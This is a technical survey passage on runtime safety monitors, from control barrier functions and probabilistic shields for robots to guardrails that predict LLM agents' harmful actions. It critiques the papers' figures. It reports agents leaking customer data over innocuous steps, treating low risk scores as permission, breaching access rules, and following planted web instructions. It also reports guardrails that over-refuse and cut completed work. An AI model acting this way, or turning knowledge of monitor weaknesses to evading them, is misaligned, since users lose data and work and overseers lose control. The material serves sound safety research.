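An invariant such as "keep away from the wall" concerns one state at a time, but some safety requirements depend on what has already happened. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) extends the induction to any safety property written in temporal logic. Its validating agent tracks the history with a small state machine, like the one in Schneider's example that records whether a program has read a file. Whether a state is recoverable then depends on both the system's physical state and this record.

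The algorithm starts with a region in which a backup controller can satisfy the requirement forever. At each step, the agent gets the planned commands from the proposer and simulates them one by one. If the plan returns the system to the region without breaking the requirement, the agent carries out the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, it carries out the rest of the previous plan and then permanently hands control to the backup. By the theorem, a system that starts inside the region will always satisfy the requirement.

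The proposer can therefore take the system outside the region where the backup works, as long as it has a plan to return. To check a plan of up to *N* + 1 commands, the agent makes up to *N* + 1 one-step predictions. If it makes ten checks a second and each plan covers five seconds, it needs 50 predictions per check, or 500 a second. When the model has bounded errors, the agent has to predict a set of states at each step, and the proposer has to supply rules for reacting to different states instead of fixed commands.

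Abate and colleagues demonstrated this on a model car that a person drove by remote control. The car was allowed to pass a marker 2.54 metres from the start only at more than 2 m/s. The driver first accelerated enough to pass the marker safely, then gave commands that might have made the car pass too slowly. The agent ignored them and completed the stored plan, and the car passed the marker fast enough. The agent couldn't rely on braking instead, because by then the car might not have been able to stop before the marker. The published test is a single run, so it doesn't measure the method's reliability.

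### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching replaces the whole action even when a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function lets the validating agent make that correction. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The agent allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*·*h*,

where *α* is a positive constant. Deep inside the region, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it must fall slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

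Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from a wall, and the planner sets its speed directly. The designer can choose *h* = distance − 0.3, which falls at the robot's speed as it approaches. With *α* = 1 per second, the condition becomes

speed ≤ 1·(distance − 0.3).

At 0.8 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s, so the agent reduces a proposed 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a proposed 0.4 m/s alone. If the planner keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the robot slows smoothly. It is 0.48 metres from the wall after one second and 0.37 metres after two, and it never reaches 0.3 metres. If the robot's position may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the agent subtracts that from the distance, and the limit at 0.8 metres falls to 0.4 m/s.

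The choice of *α* matters because a real agent checks only at intervals. With *α* = 3 per second, the speed limit 0.8 metres from the wall would be 1.5 m/s. If the agent checked every half second, the robot could travel 0.75 metres before the next check and end up 5 centimetres from the wall. Hsu and colleagues give a condition that prevents this. For a constant *α*, *α* multiplied by the interval must be less than 1.

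The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a robot with ordinary brakes, *h* must also depend on speed, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance. With a valid *h*, a computer can usually find the closest safe command quickly, even for a machine with several motors. Finding *h* is much harder, and Hsu and colleagues note that current methods tend to work only for restricted types of system.

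*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of intervention in simulation. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approached another from 9.85 kilometres away. The approaching spacecraft's speed limit fell as it got closer, to about 0.6 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact. The main controller ignored the limits, and four designs corrected it.

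| Type of intervention | How it identifies safe states | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Formula | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Smallest change | Formula | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Switching | Simulated fallback | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Smallest change | Simulated fallback | 13.33 | Looked the same as smallest change with a formula |

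All four designs kept the spacecraft within its limits. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula when one is available, switching when computing power is scarce, and making the smallest change in real operations when the computer can handle it. The times are averages over 100 simulations and are given only as relative values, so they don't show whether any design would run fast enough on a spacecraft's own processor.

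The designs that simulated a fallback looked only five seconds ahead. In that time, the 1-newton thrust could change the spacecraft's speed by only about 0.4 m/s in each direction. This is usually too little for the simulation to show the spacecraft reaching its fallback parking orbit, so the simulation alone doesn't meet the requirements of the induction proof.

The paper argues separately that the thrusters are strong enough to keep the spacecraft within the limits from anywhere up to 10 kilometres away. However, the printed calculation seems to compare the thrust with an acceleration without dividing by the spacecraft's mass. With the mass included, the stated condition would require about 3.4 newtons of thrust. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the thrusters may still be strong enough, but the published proof doesn't establish that they are.

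These filters are also hard to program by hand. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a Python framework that calculates the necessary derivatives automatically. This removes one source of mistakes, but someone still has to supply the right equations and limits.

### Shields computed from a probabilistic model

Planning for the worst case can rule out every useful action. A robot that might slip on a smooth floor could never pass a staircase if it had to be certain of not falling. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance that it will break an invariant is small enough.

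Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that a shield can remove unsafe actions before the proposer chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Using a discrete probabilistic model, software calculates for each action

risk = sum over the possible next states of (probability of that state × lowest risk available from it).

Suppose the robot has a 2 percent chance of falling if it moves close to the stairs. If it gets past, its safest route onwards has a risk of 0.5 percent. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 2.5 percent. A detour with a 0.1 percent chance of a fall before the same onward route has a total risk of about 0.6 percent. A shield that limits total risk to 1 percent would block the move past the stairs and allow the detour.

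However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot takes 100 actions that each have a 0.6 percent chance of a fall, the chance of at least one fall is about 45 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a risk budget for the whole run. With a budget of 1 percent, an action with a 0.6 percent chance of a fall leaves about 0.4 percent for the rest of the run, so the shield would refuse a second such action.

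Their shield also allows for errors in the model's probabilities, which engineers often estimate from recorded trials and treat as exact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate a range for each probability and make the shield safe for the worst values in every range. If all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, the whole run stays within its risk budget. In their experiments, the ranges were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence.

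That confidence requires a lot of data, because all the ranges have to be right at once. For a single probability, 1,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of a few tenths of a percent, as with the robot's left turns. In a model with 10,000 probabilities, each range has to be wider to keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, so the same 1,000 trials give a limit of about 1.3 percent. Trials also can't prove that an event never happens, so engineers have to know which events are possible, or assume that any possible event has at least some minimum probability.

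Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the methods in three simulated environments, including a version of the game Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when data was limited. The new shields met it but earned lower rewards until there was more data. With very little data, however, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. That is too few to confirm a very low failure rate, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test results.

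Other recent work deals with models that are still incomplete when the system starts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recalculate the shield as the system gathers data. The shield may be very cautious at first and become less so as the estimates improve. The designer has to decide how often to recalculate it and how much the system may explore to learn.

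*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need a complete model. It learns to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions, such as crossing a junction, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the system performed its tasks equally well. But the learned estimate has no stated limit on its error, so the induction proof doesn't apply.

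Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for systems such as robot vacuum cleaners, where an occasional failure does little harm. They are more doubtful about relying on them for self-driving cars, because a car can fail every time in some rare situation and still have a good overall record. A buyer should therefore ask in which situations the permitted failures occur, as well as how many there are.

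### What breaks the guarantee

An incorrect dynamics model is the most obvious problem. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall at 1 m/s, and a wet floor has reduced its braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². It brakes when the validating agent commands it to and still hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. The calculation was correct, but the real braking was outside the assumed range. Widening the range to include wet floors would restore the guarantee, but the robot would have to keep further from walls even on dry floors, unless it could detect whether the floor was wet.

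A late verdict breaks the guarantee too. The same robot on a dry floor has 5 centimetres to spare, so a verdict that arrives a tenth of a second late makes it hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Designers can add the longest possible checking time to the robot's reaction delay, but only if they know that time. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that saves memory by analysing upcoming actions while the system runs, but the analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so it suits a system that can safely wait for an answer. Black-box Simplex handles late verdicts better because its stored sequence is ready to use, but frequent delays would leave the proposer with little control.

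Conflicting rules may also leave no acceptable action, as with the delivery robot in the fire exit. A barrier function then has no command to return. A stored plan helps if the agent checked it against every rule and the people nearby are moving as predicted. But the proof requires a recoverable starting state, so the plan doesn't help if someone switches the robot on when it is already trapped. Even an available fallback may not be safe in practice, because its safety depends on more than the invariants in the proof.

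Other agents are the hardest case, because their behaviour has no obvious limit. The robot takes 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres to stop from 1 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.05 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking while they are still at least 1.5 metres apart. If the person keeps walking, they can still bump into the stationary robot. Braking can therefore guarantee only that the robot is at rest if they touch, as long as nobody approaches faster than the assumed 1.5 m/s.

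A robot that assumes the worst about everyone may find no safe path through a crowd and stand still, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues review methods that assume less extreme behaviour, for instance that drivers follow traffic rules or that a pedestrian will continue much as before. The robot can then move more freely, but the safety guarantee no longer covers a driver who runs a red light.

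Areas the robot can't see are easier to handle if nothing in them moves. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot can explore an unmapped building without hitting anything if it always keeps enough room to stop within space its sensors have already shown to be clear. The robot doesn't have to predict what is round the corner, because it treats everything unseen as an obstacle. The proof fails if a person can step out of the unseen area into space that was clear a moment ago. The designer then has to assume a maximum speed for people the robot hasn't seen.

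## Checking an action with learned predictions

A robot's validating agent can calculate a stopping distance, but no equations describe what an office network or a website will do after a command. A tool-using agent's world model has to come from records of earlier runs or from a language model's general knowledge of computers. Nobody can firmly bound such a model's error, so the induction proof doesn't apply. Developers use these models because the usual alternative, judging each action by how it looks, misses harm that develops over several steps.

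### Harm that builds up over harmless steps

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds in a working file, and sends the summary through an external email service, with the raw customer data in the same message. A check that looked at each step separately would probably pass them all, because reading and sending emails are both ordinary office work.

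Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of a Claude model on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. A language model then checked each action in 72 of those runs without access to earlier actions. It flagged 20 of the 38 runs that contained a violation, but also 13 of the 34 safe runs. When it was also given the three previous actions, it flagged 22 of the runs with a violation and 16 of the safe runs.

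Sometimes an agent's history shows no harm because the damage comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets a project running by changing the version of Python for the whole computer. This breaks other programs that relied on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the operating system. To prevent such damage, a check has to predict the later effects of an action before the agent takes it.

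### Learning an agent's habits

A Markov model is a discrete probabilistic model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

Suppose that in recorded runs an office agent opens private data in 30 percent of steps and, once it has done so, leaks some of it in 10 percent of steps. An agent that has opened nothing private then has a 7.8 percent chance of causing a leak within three steps. Once it has opened private data, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. A monitor with a 20 percent limit would therefore intervene when the agent asks to open the data, before there is any message to check. In 73 percent of these cases, though, no leak would have followed within those three steps.

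The calculation resembles a probabilistic shield's, but the shield assumes that the agent will take the safest available actions afterward, whereas this model describes what the agent usually does. Replacing the agent's language model or rewriting its instructions may make the model's predictions invalid.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds the model while the agent works. The developer defines the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a line of code that reports each step. A background program updates the model's probabilities and regularly passes the model to a model checker, which calculates quantities such as the chance of success. If a result crosses a limit, the system can alert a person or respond automatically.

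Koohestani applied *AgentGuard* to an agent that repairs software, with states such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". *AgentGuard* uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. The model checker can compute the highest possible chance of success, which assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. For safety, a designer would want to know the highest possible chance of a violation, which assumes the worst choices. Koohestani presents a proof of concept and does not report a detection rate. A model built from observed frequencies starts with no data, and it assigns zero probability to a violation that has never happened.

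*ProbGuard*, first called Pro2Guard, learns its model before deployment. Wang and Wei (2025) illustrate the method with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. Experts choose the true-or-false facts that define a state: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. They also mark the unsafe combination.
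2. The system records runs, converts them into these states and counts the moves between them. It adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible. If the robot has left a state 50 times and four moves are possible, a move it has never made gets a probability of 1 in 54.
3. At run time, the monitor finds the current state and looks up the probability that the robot will never reach the unsafe one.
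4. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to its instructions and lets it reconsider.

The table shows the results for a simulated household agent.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
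| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all the unsafe outcomes but also cut the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks but allowed about five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping it.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car, and it gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold also caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 15.84 seconds and a hundredth of a second ahead. The check itself takes about a tenth of a second, which is longer than the shortest warning.

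They learned each model from only 30 runs. By their own calculation, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to formally guarantee, at 95 percent confidence, that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. Even then, a state with an estimated 90 percent chance of staying safe might have only an 80 percent chance.

More runs also can't fix a poor choice of states, such as one that omits a pan of oil on the stove. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

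*SafetyDrift* reduces the problem by including some history in the state. Its state records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A monitor based on this model flagged 36 of the 38 runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. In communication tasks, even an agent at a "mild" risk level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps, while in debugging and system administration the chance stayed below 5 percent. A single threshold for every kind of task would therefore work poorly.

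These figures probably make the monitor look better than it is. The rules that update its state for most steps also helped decide which runs counted as violations, an advantage the language-model judge didn't have. The rules can't read the content of a message, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had carefully removed the private details. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a model with no state for finishing the task, which leads them to conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. In their own data, however, 65 of the 67 debugging runs ended without a violation.

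### Asking a language model what will happen

*SafePred* uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action, so it needs no hand-made list of states. Chen, Liao and colleagues designed it for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

1. Before deployment, a language model extracts rules from policy documents and merges duplicates. The designers add a general rule that every action should serve the user's task.
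2. The agent proposes an action. The predicting model receives it along with a description of the screen, the task, the agent's current plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps.
3. The model predicts what will change on the screen. It also predicts the longer-term effects, such as whether the action will help finish the task, get in the way of later steps or be impossible to undo.
4. It lists the rules that the action would violate, with an explanation and a risk score.
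5. If the score is within the limit, the action runs. Otherwise the model explains what would go wrong and suggests a safer approach. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one test, an agent running an administrator's script was about to enter the word "password" as the password, which might have ended up in logs or saved scripts. After receiving guidance, it stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user. *SafePred* describes long-term effects in general terms because simulating a long series of screens would let errors accumulate.

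Chen, Liao and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent, and compared it with HarmonyGuard, which judges actions only by the current situation. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, some with planted instructions and some in which the agent's own carelessness could do harm. In WASP, the instructions are planted in websites.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: policy kept | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: policy kept | WASP: task completed |
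|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| *SafePred* | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Both safety and completion improved, which is rare for a guardrail, but the evidence about long-term harm is limited. WASP contains only immediate risks, and 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks. Without a guardrail, the agent already followed the policy in 41 of those 44, so *SafePred* could improve the result by only three tasks. The paper reports a completion rate of 35 percent for this group, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. The other published numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with *SafePred* and 10 without a guardrail.

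*SafePred*'s guidance may matter more than its predictions. When Chen, Liao and colleagues had several guardrails label individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, *SafePred* was right 90.6 percent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain why the agent completed so many more tasks with *SafePred*. *SafePred* also nearly doubled the number of tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge, and tripled the average running time. With a smaller model trained to make the same predictions, the agent followed the policy in 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks, but its completion rate fell back to 23 percent.

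### A compact memory with two risk scores

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes its prediction without generating text. It reports an average of 25 milliseconds per check, over 400 times faster than *SafePred* in its tests.

A small language model first converts the task, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then updates a summary of the run so far. The summary has a fixed size, so the network never has to reprocess the whole history. The network uses the summary and the proposed action to predict the next summary and calculate two scores.

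The immediate score estimates whether this action would cause harm now, while the accumulating score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. To train the network to predict the accumulating score, Lin and colleagues labelled the harmful step and the step just before it 1, the step two before the harmful one 0.51, the step three before it 0.26, and all earlier steps 0.

*DreamGuard* smooths the accumulating score in two ways, with a running average and with an average over the last few steps, and combines both with the immediate score. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

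combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − running average) × (1 − recent average).

Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.76, so several weak signals can together indicate a high risk.

*DreamGuard* blocks an action if its immediate score reaches the block threshold. If the immediate score is below that threshold but the combined risk reaches the hold threshold, it holds the action for a more cautious response. Otherwise, it lets the action pass.

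Lin and colleagues trained the system on some of the *SafetyDrift* runs and tested it on others. In 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, it intervened before the first harmful step, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of safe runs. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs, so the test was small. Several of the rival systems' early-warning figures match a set of 31 runs instead, which makes the comparison less certain.

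The paper's own example of accumulating risk is less impressive. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package. The combined risk rises to 0.34 as the agent reads a security report, falls to 0.007, and then jumps to 0.92 when the agent asks to contact the public site that distributes Python packages. *DreamGuard* holds this request, so it intervenes at the labelled hazard rather than before it. A user might also consider the request part of the job, since checking that site is a normal way to find a newer version.

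In the online test, Lin and colleagues attached each guardrail to a GPT-5.1 agent with simulated tools. The agent handled 9 of 48 unsafe cases safely without a guardrail (18.75 percent) and 35 with *DreamGuard* (72.92 percent), which still left 13 that ended unsafely. With *DreamGuard*, the agent's usefulness score on 52 harmless cases fell from 94.23 to 90.38 percent, a difference of two cases. With the next-safest guardrail, the agent handled 32 unsafe cases safely and was equally useful.

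### What calibrated thresholds guarantee

*DreamGuard* sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, a method that turns a score into a decision with a known rate of one kind of error. The method works regardless of what the scores mean or how the network produces them.

Suppose a designer has 99 safe runs that were not used in training and wants false alarms in at most 5 percent of safe runs. The designer finds the highest combined risk in each run, because a single alarm interrupts the run. The designer then sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the hold threshold. If a new safe run comes from the same source as the others, its highest combined risk is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. Lin and colleagues set the block threshold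 in the same way, but use the immediate score and a lower target for false alarms.

A 5 percent target needs at least 19 safe runs. With ten, *DreamGuard*'s rule would use the highest of the ten scores, and a new safe run would score higher about 9 percent of the time.

This calculation uses no unsafe runs, so it can't limit how many of them the guardrail misses. A guardrail that gave every run a random score would have the same guarantee of at most 5 percent false alarms but would catch only about 5 percent of the unsafe runs.

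*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with models that classify phishing emails. An ordinary threshold for GPT-4o caught 88.7 percent of phishing emails but gave 1.5 percent false alarms, above the target of 1 percent. Conformal calibration reduced false alarms to 0.1 percent, but the share of phishing emails caught fell to 56.4 percent. GPT-4o had used only ten different scores, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. Averaging three varied answers per email gave 105 different scores, and the calibrated system then caught 73.2 percent with 0.5 percent false alarms. Designers who use a language model's risk score should check how many different values it returns.

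The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling the old ones. When Lin and colleagues tested *DreamGuard* on three other benchmarks with the thresholds from *SafetyDrift*, false alarms rose from 3.7 percent to between 9.8 and 29.4 percent. In the online test, the target allowed false alarms in up to 60 percent of safe runs. The agent remained useful in practice, but the guarantee was very weak, so a buyer should ask for the target as well as the result.

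Calibrating on unsafe runs would limit misses instead. With 99 unsafe runs, the designer would take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these. A new unsafe run from the same source would then have at most a 5 percent chance of staying below the threshold. This gives no protection against a new kind of attack, and it may cause many false alarms if the model gives safe and unsafe runs similar scores.

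Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied a robot pouring from an opaque bottle. For over half of the movements that spilled rice, a model that used only a camera had predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill, because the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. Conformal calibration made the robot safer but also more cautious. Adding a touch sensor largely solved the problem by supplying the missing information.

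### Testing whether the predictions matter

A guardrail can improve safety without predicting anything well, for instance by refusing so often that the agent does very little. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the predictions themselves cause the improvement.

The researchers compared three levels of prediction. At the lowest, the agent worked without predictions. At the middle level, it could ask a language model to predict an action's consequences and could ignore the answer. At the highest, a binding check modelled on *SafePred* examined each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any action the check rejected. Four models proposed actions, and each normally made its own predictions too. The models worked in two environments, one with digital office tasks and one with simulated household tasks.

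The table gives the scores for safety and task completion on the digital tasks, both out of 100.

| Proposer | No prediction | Optional prediction | Binding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

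Optional predictions made two of the four agents slightly less safe. The binding check improved safety for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. On the digital tasks, it used about 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions, and on the household tasks about 3.2 times as many.

In the household environment, the share of runs confirmed to be both safe and successful rose from 20.4 to 33.0 percent for Gemini but fell for the other three models. Small differences in this environment may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested an optional prediction there, yet it scored 5.5 points lower with predictions available than without them.

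Agents that did ask for a prediction often used it badly. On the digital tasks, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20 percent. Some treated a low risk score as permission. After receiving a prediction of zero risk, one agent filed the compliance report it had prepared without changing it, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

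Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recorded runs. The models had to predict whether an action up to six steps ahead would be risky on the digital tasks, or up to three steps ahead on the household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy changed little. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate but detects none of the risky ones.

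Part of this decline is unavoidable. To predict the risk four steps ahead, the model also has to predict what the agent will do in between, and the recording contains only one of many ways the run could have continued. One model's recall stayed fairly steady, though.

In the final experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the binding check's feedback on the digital tasks. The most drastic version inverted the feedback, so the check refused actions it had judged safe and passed those it had judged risky. Another version replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox. The scores again measure safety and completion.

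| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models got higher safety scores when the check's predictions were inverted than when it worked properly. Gemini got a perfect safety score but achieved almost nothing. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the inverted check refused most of them, which probably explains the higher scores. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to open a file can't leak it by email later, even if the check would have allowed the email.

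A buyer therefore can't tell a good guardrail from a broken one by its safety score alone. The buyer should also ask what share of tasks the agent completed safely, and how it performed on harmless tasks with and without the guardrail. A tester can also make the guardrail refuse the same number of actions at random. If the agent is then just as safe and completes as much of its work, the predictions add nothing.

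The sandbox results also show that checking one action at a time has limits, since an accurate result for one action doesn't show whether a later one will be safe. Real evidence made Gemini about ten points safer than predictions did, but it didn't help the other two models, and violations remained with all three.

In one household run, a binding check failed without any tampering. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked this and returned advice to switch off the strip first, but the strip couldn't be switched off. The agent then proposed pouring again. Although nothing had made the situation safer, the model now estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the check allowed the action.

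### What the designers can answer

The results with inverted predictions also support the designers. Inverting the predictions lowered Qwen's completion score from 82.4 to 13.7, so the normal verdicts clearly contained useful information. The other kinds of tampering kept the original verdict but replaced or damaged the explanation. An irrelevant explanation raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9, which suggests that good explanations mainly help the agent find another way to finish its task.

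*SafePred* reports that its agent became both safer and more successful, which an over-cautious guardrail couldn't achieve. A similar check in Zhao and colleagues' newer study improved safety on digital tasks without a matching gain in completion. The benchmarks may explain the difference. In WASP, planted instructions distract the agent from its task, so ignoring them helps with both safety and completion. The digital tasks test whether agents respect limits on access, and respecting those limits can make part of a task harder.

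Zhao and colleagues didn't test *DreamGuard*, whose online results are fairly good evidence against the objection about excessive refusals. It made 26 more of the unsafe cases safe and lost only two of the harmless ones, which random refusals would be very unlikely to achieve. It also gives the agent no prediction to misread, and its overhead is small. *ProbGuard* reports completion alongside safety at every threshold, so a buyer can see how much completion each setting gives up.

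Poor long-range prediction is also less serious when the guardrail can stop the last step towards harm. It can prevent the leak of customer data by recording that the agent has read private data and checking the email before it goes out, without having to predict the email five steps ahead. The Python upgrade is harder because the harmful step comes first and looks like a repair. A guardrail can prevent that damage only by predicting it, and *SafePred*'s 44 long-term tasks are too few to establish how reliably it can do so.

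## Choosing what happens after a violation is found

A validating agent that finds a violation still has to choose a response. The table lists the options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | When it is right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn, and let the action run | The harm would be small or easy to reverse | Nobody acts on the warning |
| Ask for a new proposal | Waiting is safe, and the proposer can use the reason for the refusal | The proposer keeps repeating itself |
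| Modify the action | A similar action is safe and still serves its purpose | The changed action is allowed but useless |
| Replace it with a fallback | The system can't wait, and a tested fallback exists | The fallback starts too late |
| Stop | The system can stay as it is without harm | It stops in a dangerous place or halfway through a job |
| Undo | The action has already taken effect, and a way back exists | Someone has already relied on the result |
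| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement or authority, and there is time | The person is slow, overloaded or badly informed |

The choice depends heavily on whether the action can be reversed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for business decisions such as insurance payouts. If an agent's assessment looks poorly supported, the controller can let a reversible action run under observation, but it sends an irreversible one to a person. If a required document is missing, it asks for the document. If the rules forbid the action for everyone, it refuses, because no reviewer would have the authority to approve it.

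Sometimes the task itself is harmful, and asking for a new proposal would only help the agent find a permitted way to do it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of refusal. One tells the agent to reconsider its next step, perhaps with a different tool. The other tells it to call no more tools and explain to the user why it can't comply.

### When stopping is dangerous

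Stopping is safe only if the system can stay stopped without breaking an invariant. A robot that halts on a level crossing may be hit by a train. A robot arm that locks its brakes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and it can circle only until its fuel runs out.

Stopping can also leave software in an unsafe state. Suppose the validating agent stops another agent's $100 transfer after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other. Finishing or undoing the transfer would be safer than stopping there. Databases prevent this problem with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. An agent that works across several companies' systems usually has no such mechanism. Its designers need to provide a way to reverse each action, and the validating agent should confirm before the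 first change that the whole sequence can be either finished or undone.

Designers should therefore name a safe state for each stage of the work and say how long it stays safe. For example, holding a payment is harmless today but may cause a missed deadline next week.

### A guardrail that learns how to recover

It is hard to write a fallback by hand for every situation a language-model agent might meet. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead trained a small language model, ReGuard, as a guardrail that learns both when to intervene and what to do.

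The method starts with a margin, a number that measures how far the system is from failure. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the money left in the budget. A negative margin means failure. ReGuard learns to estimate

value of an action = max over later choices of (the smallest margin that would ever occur).

If the best steering after a proposed action would leave a 2-metre gap to an obstacle, the action's value is 2 and ReGuard allows it. If even the best steering would end in a collision, the value is negative and ReGuard uses the action with the highest value instead. ReGuard learns these values by trial and error in a simulator.

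Pandya and colleagues tested it in three simulated settings. In the first, it steered a car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The car moved at a constant speed, so it could not brake.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| The same method with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| A fallback trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
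| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

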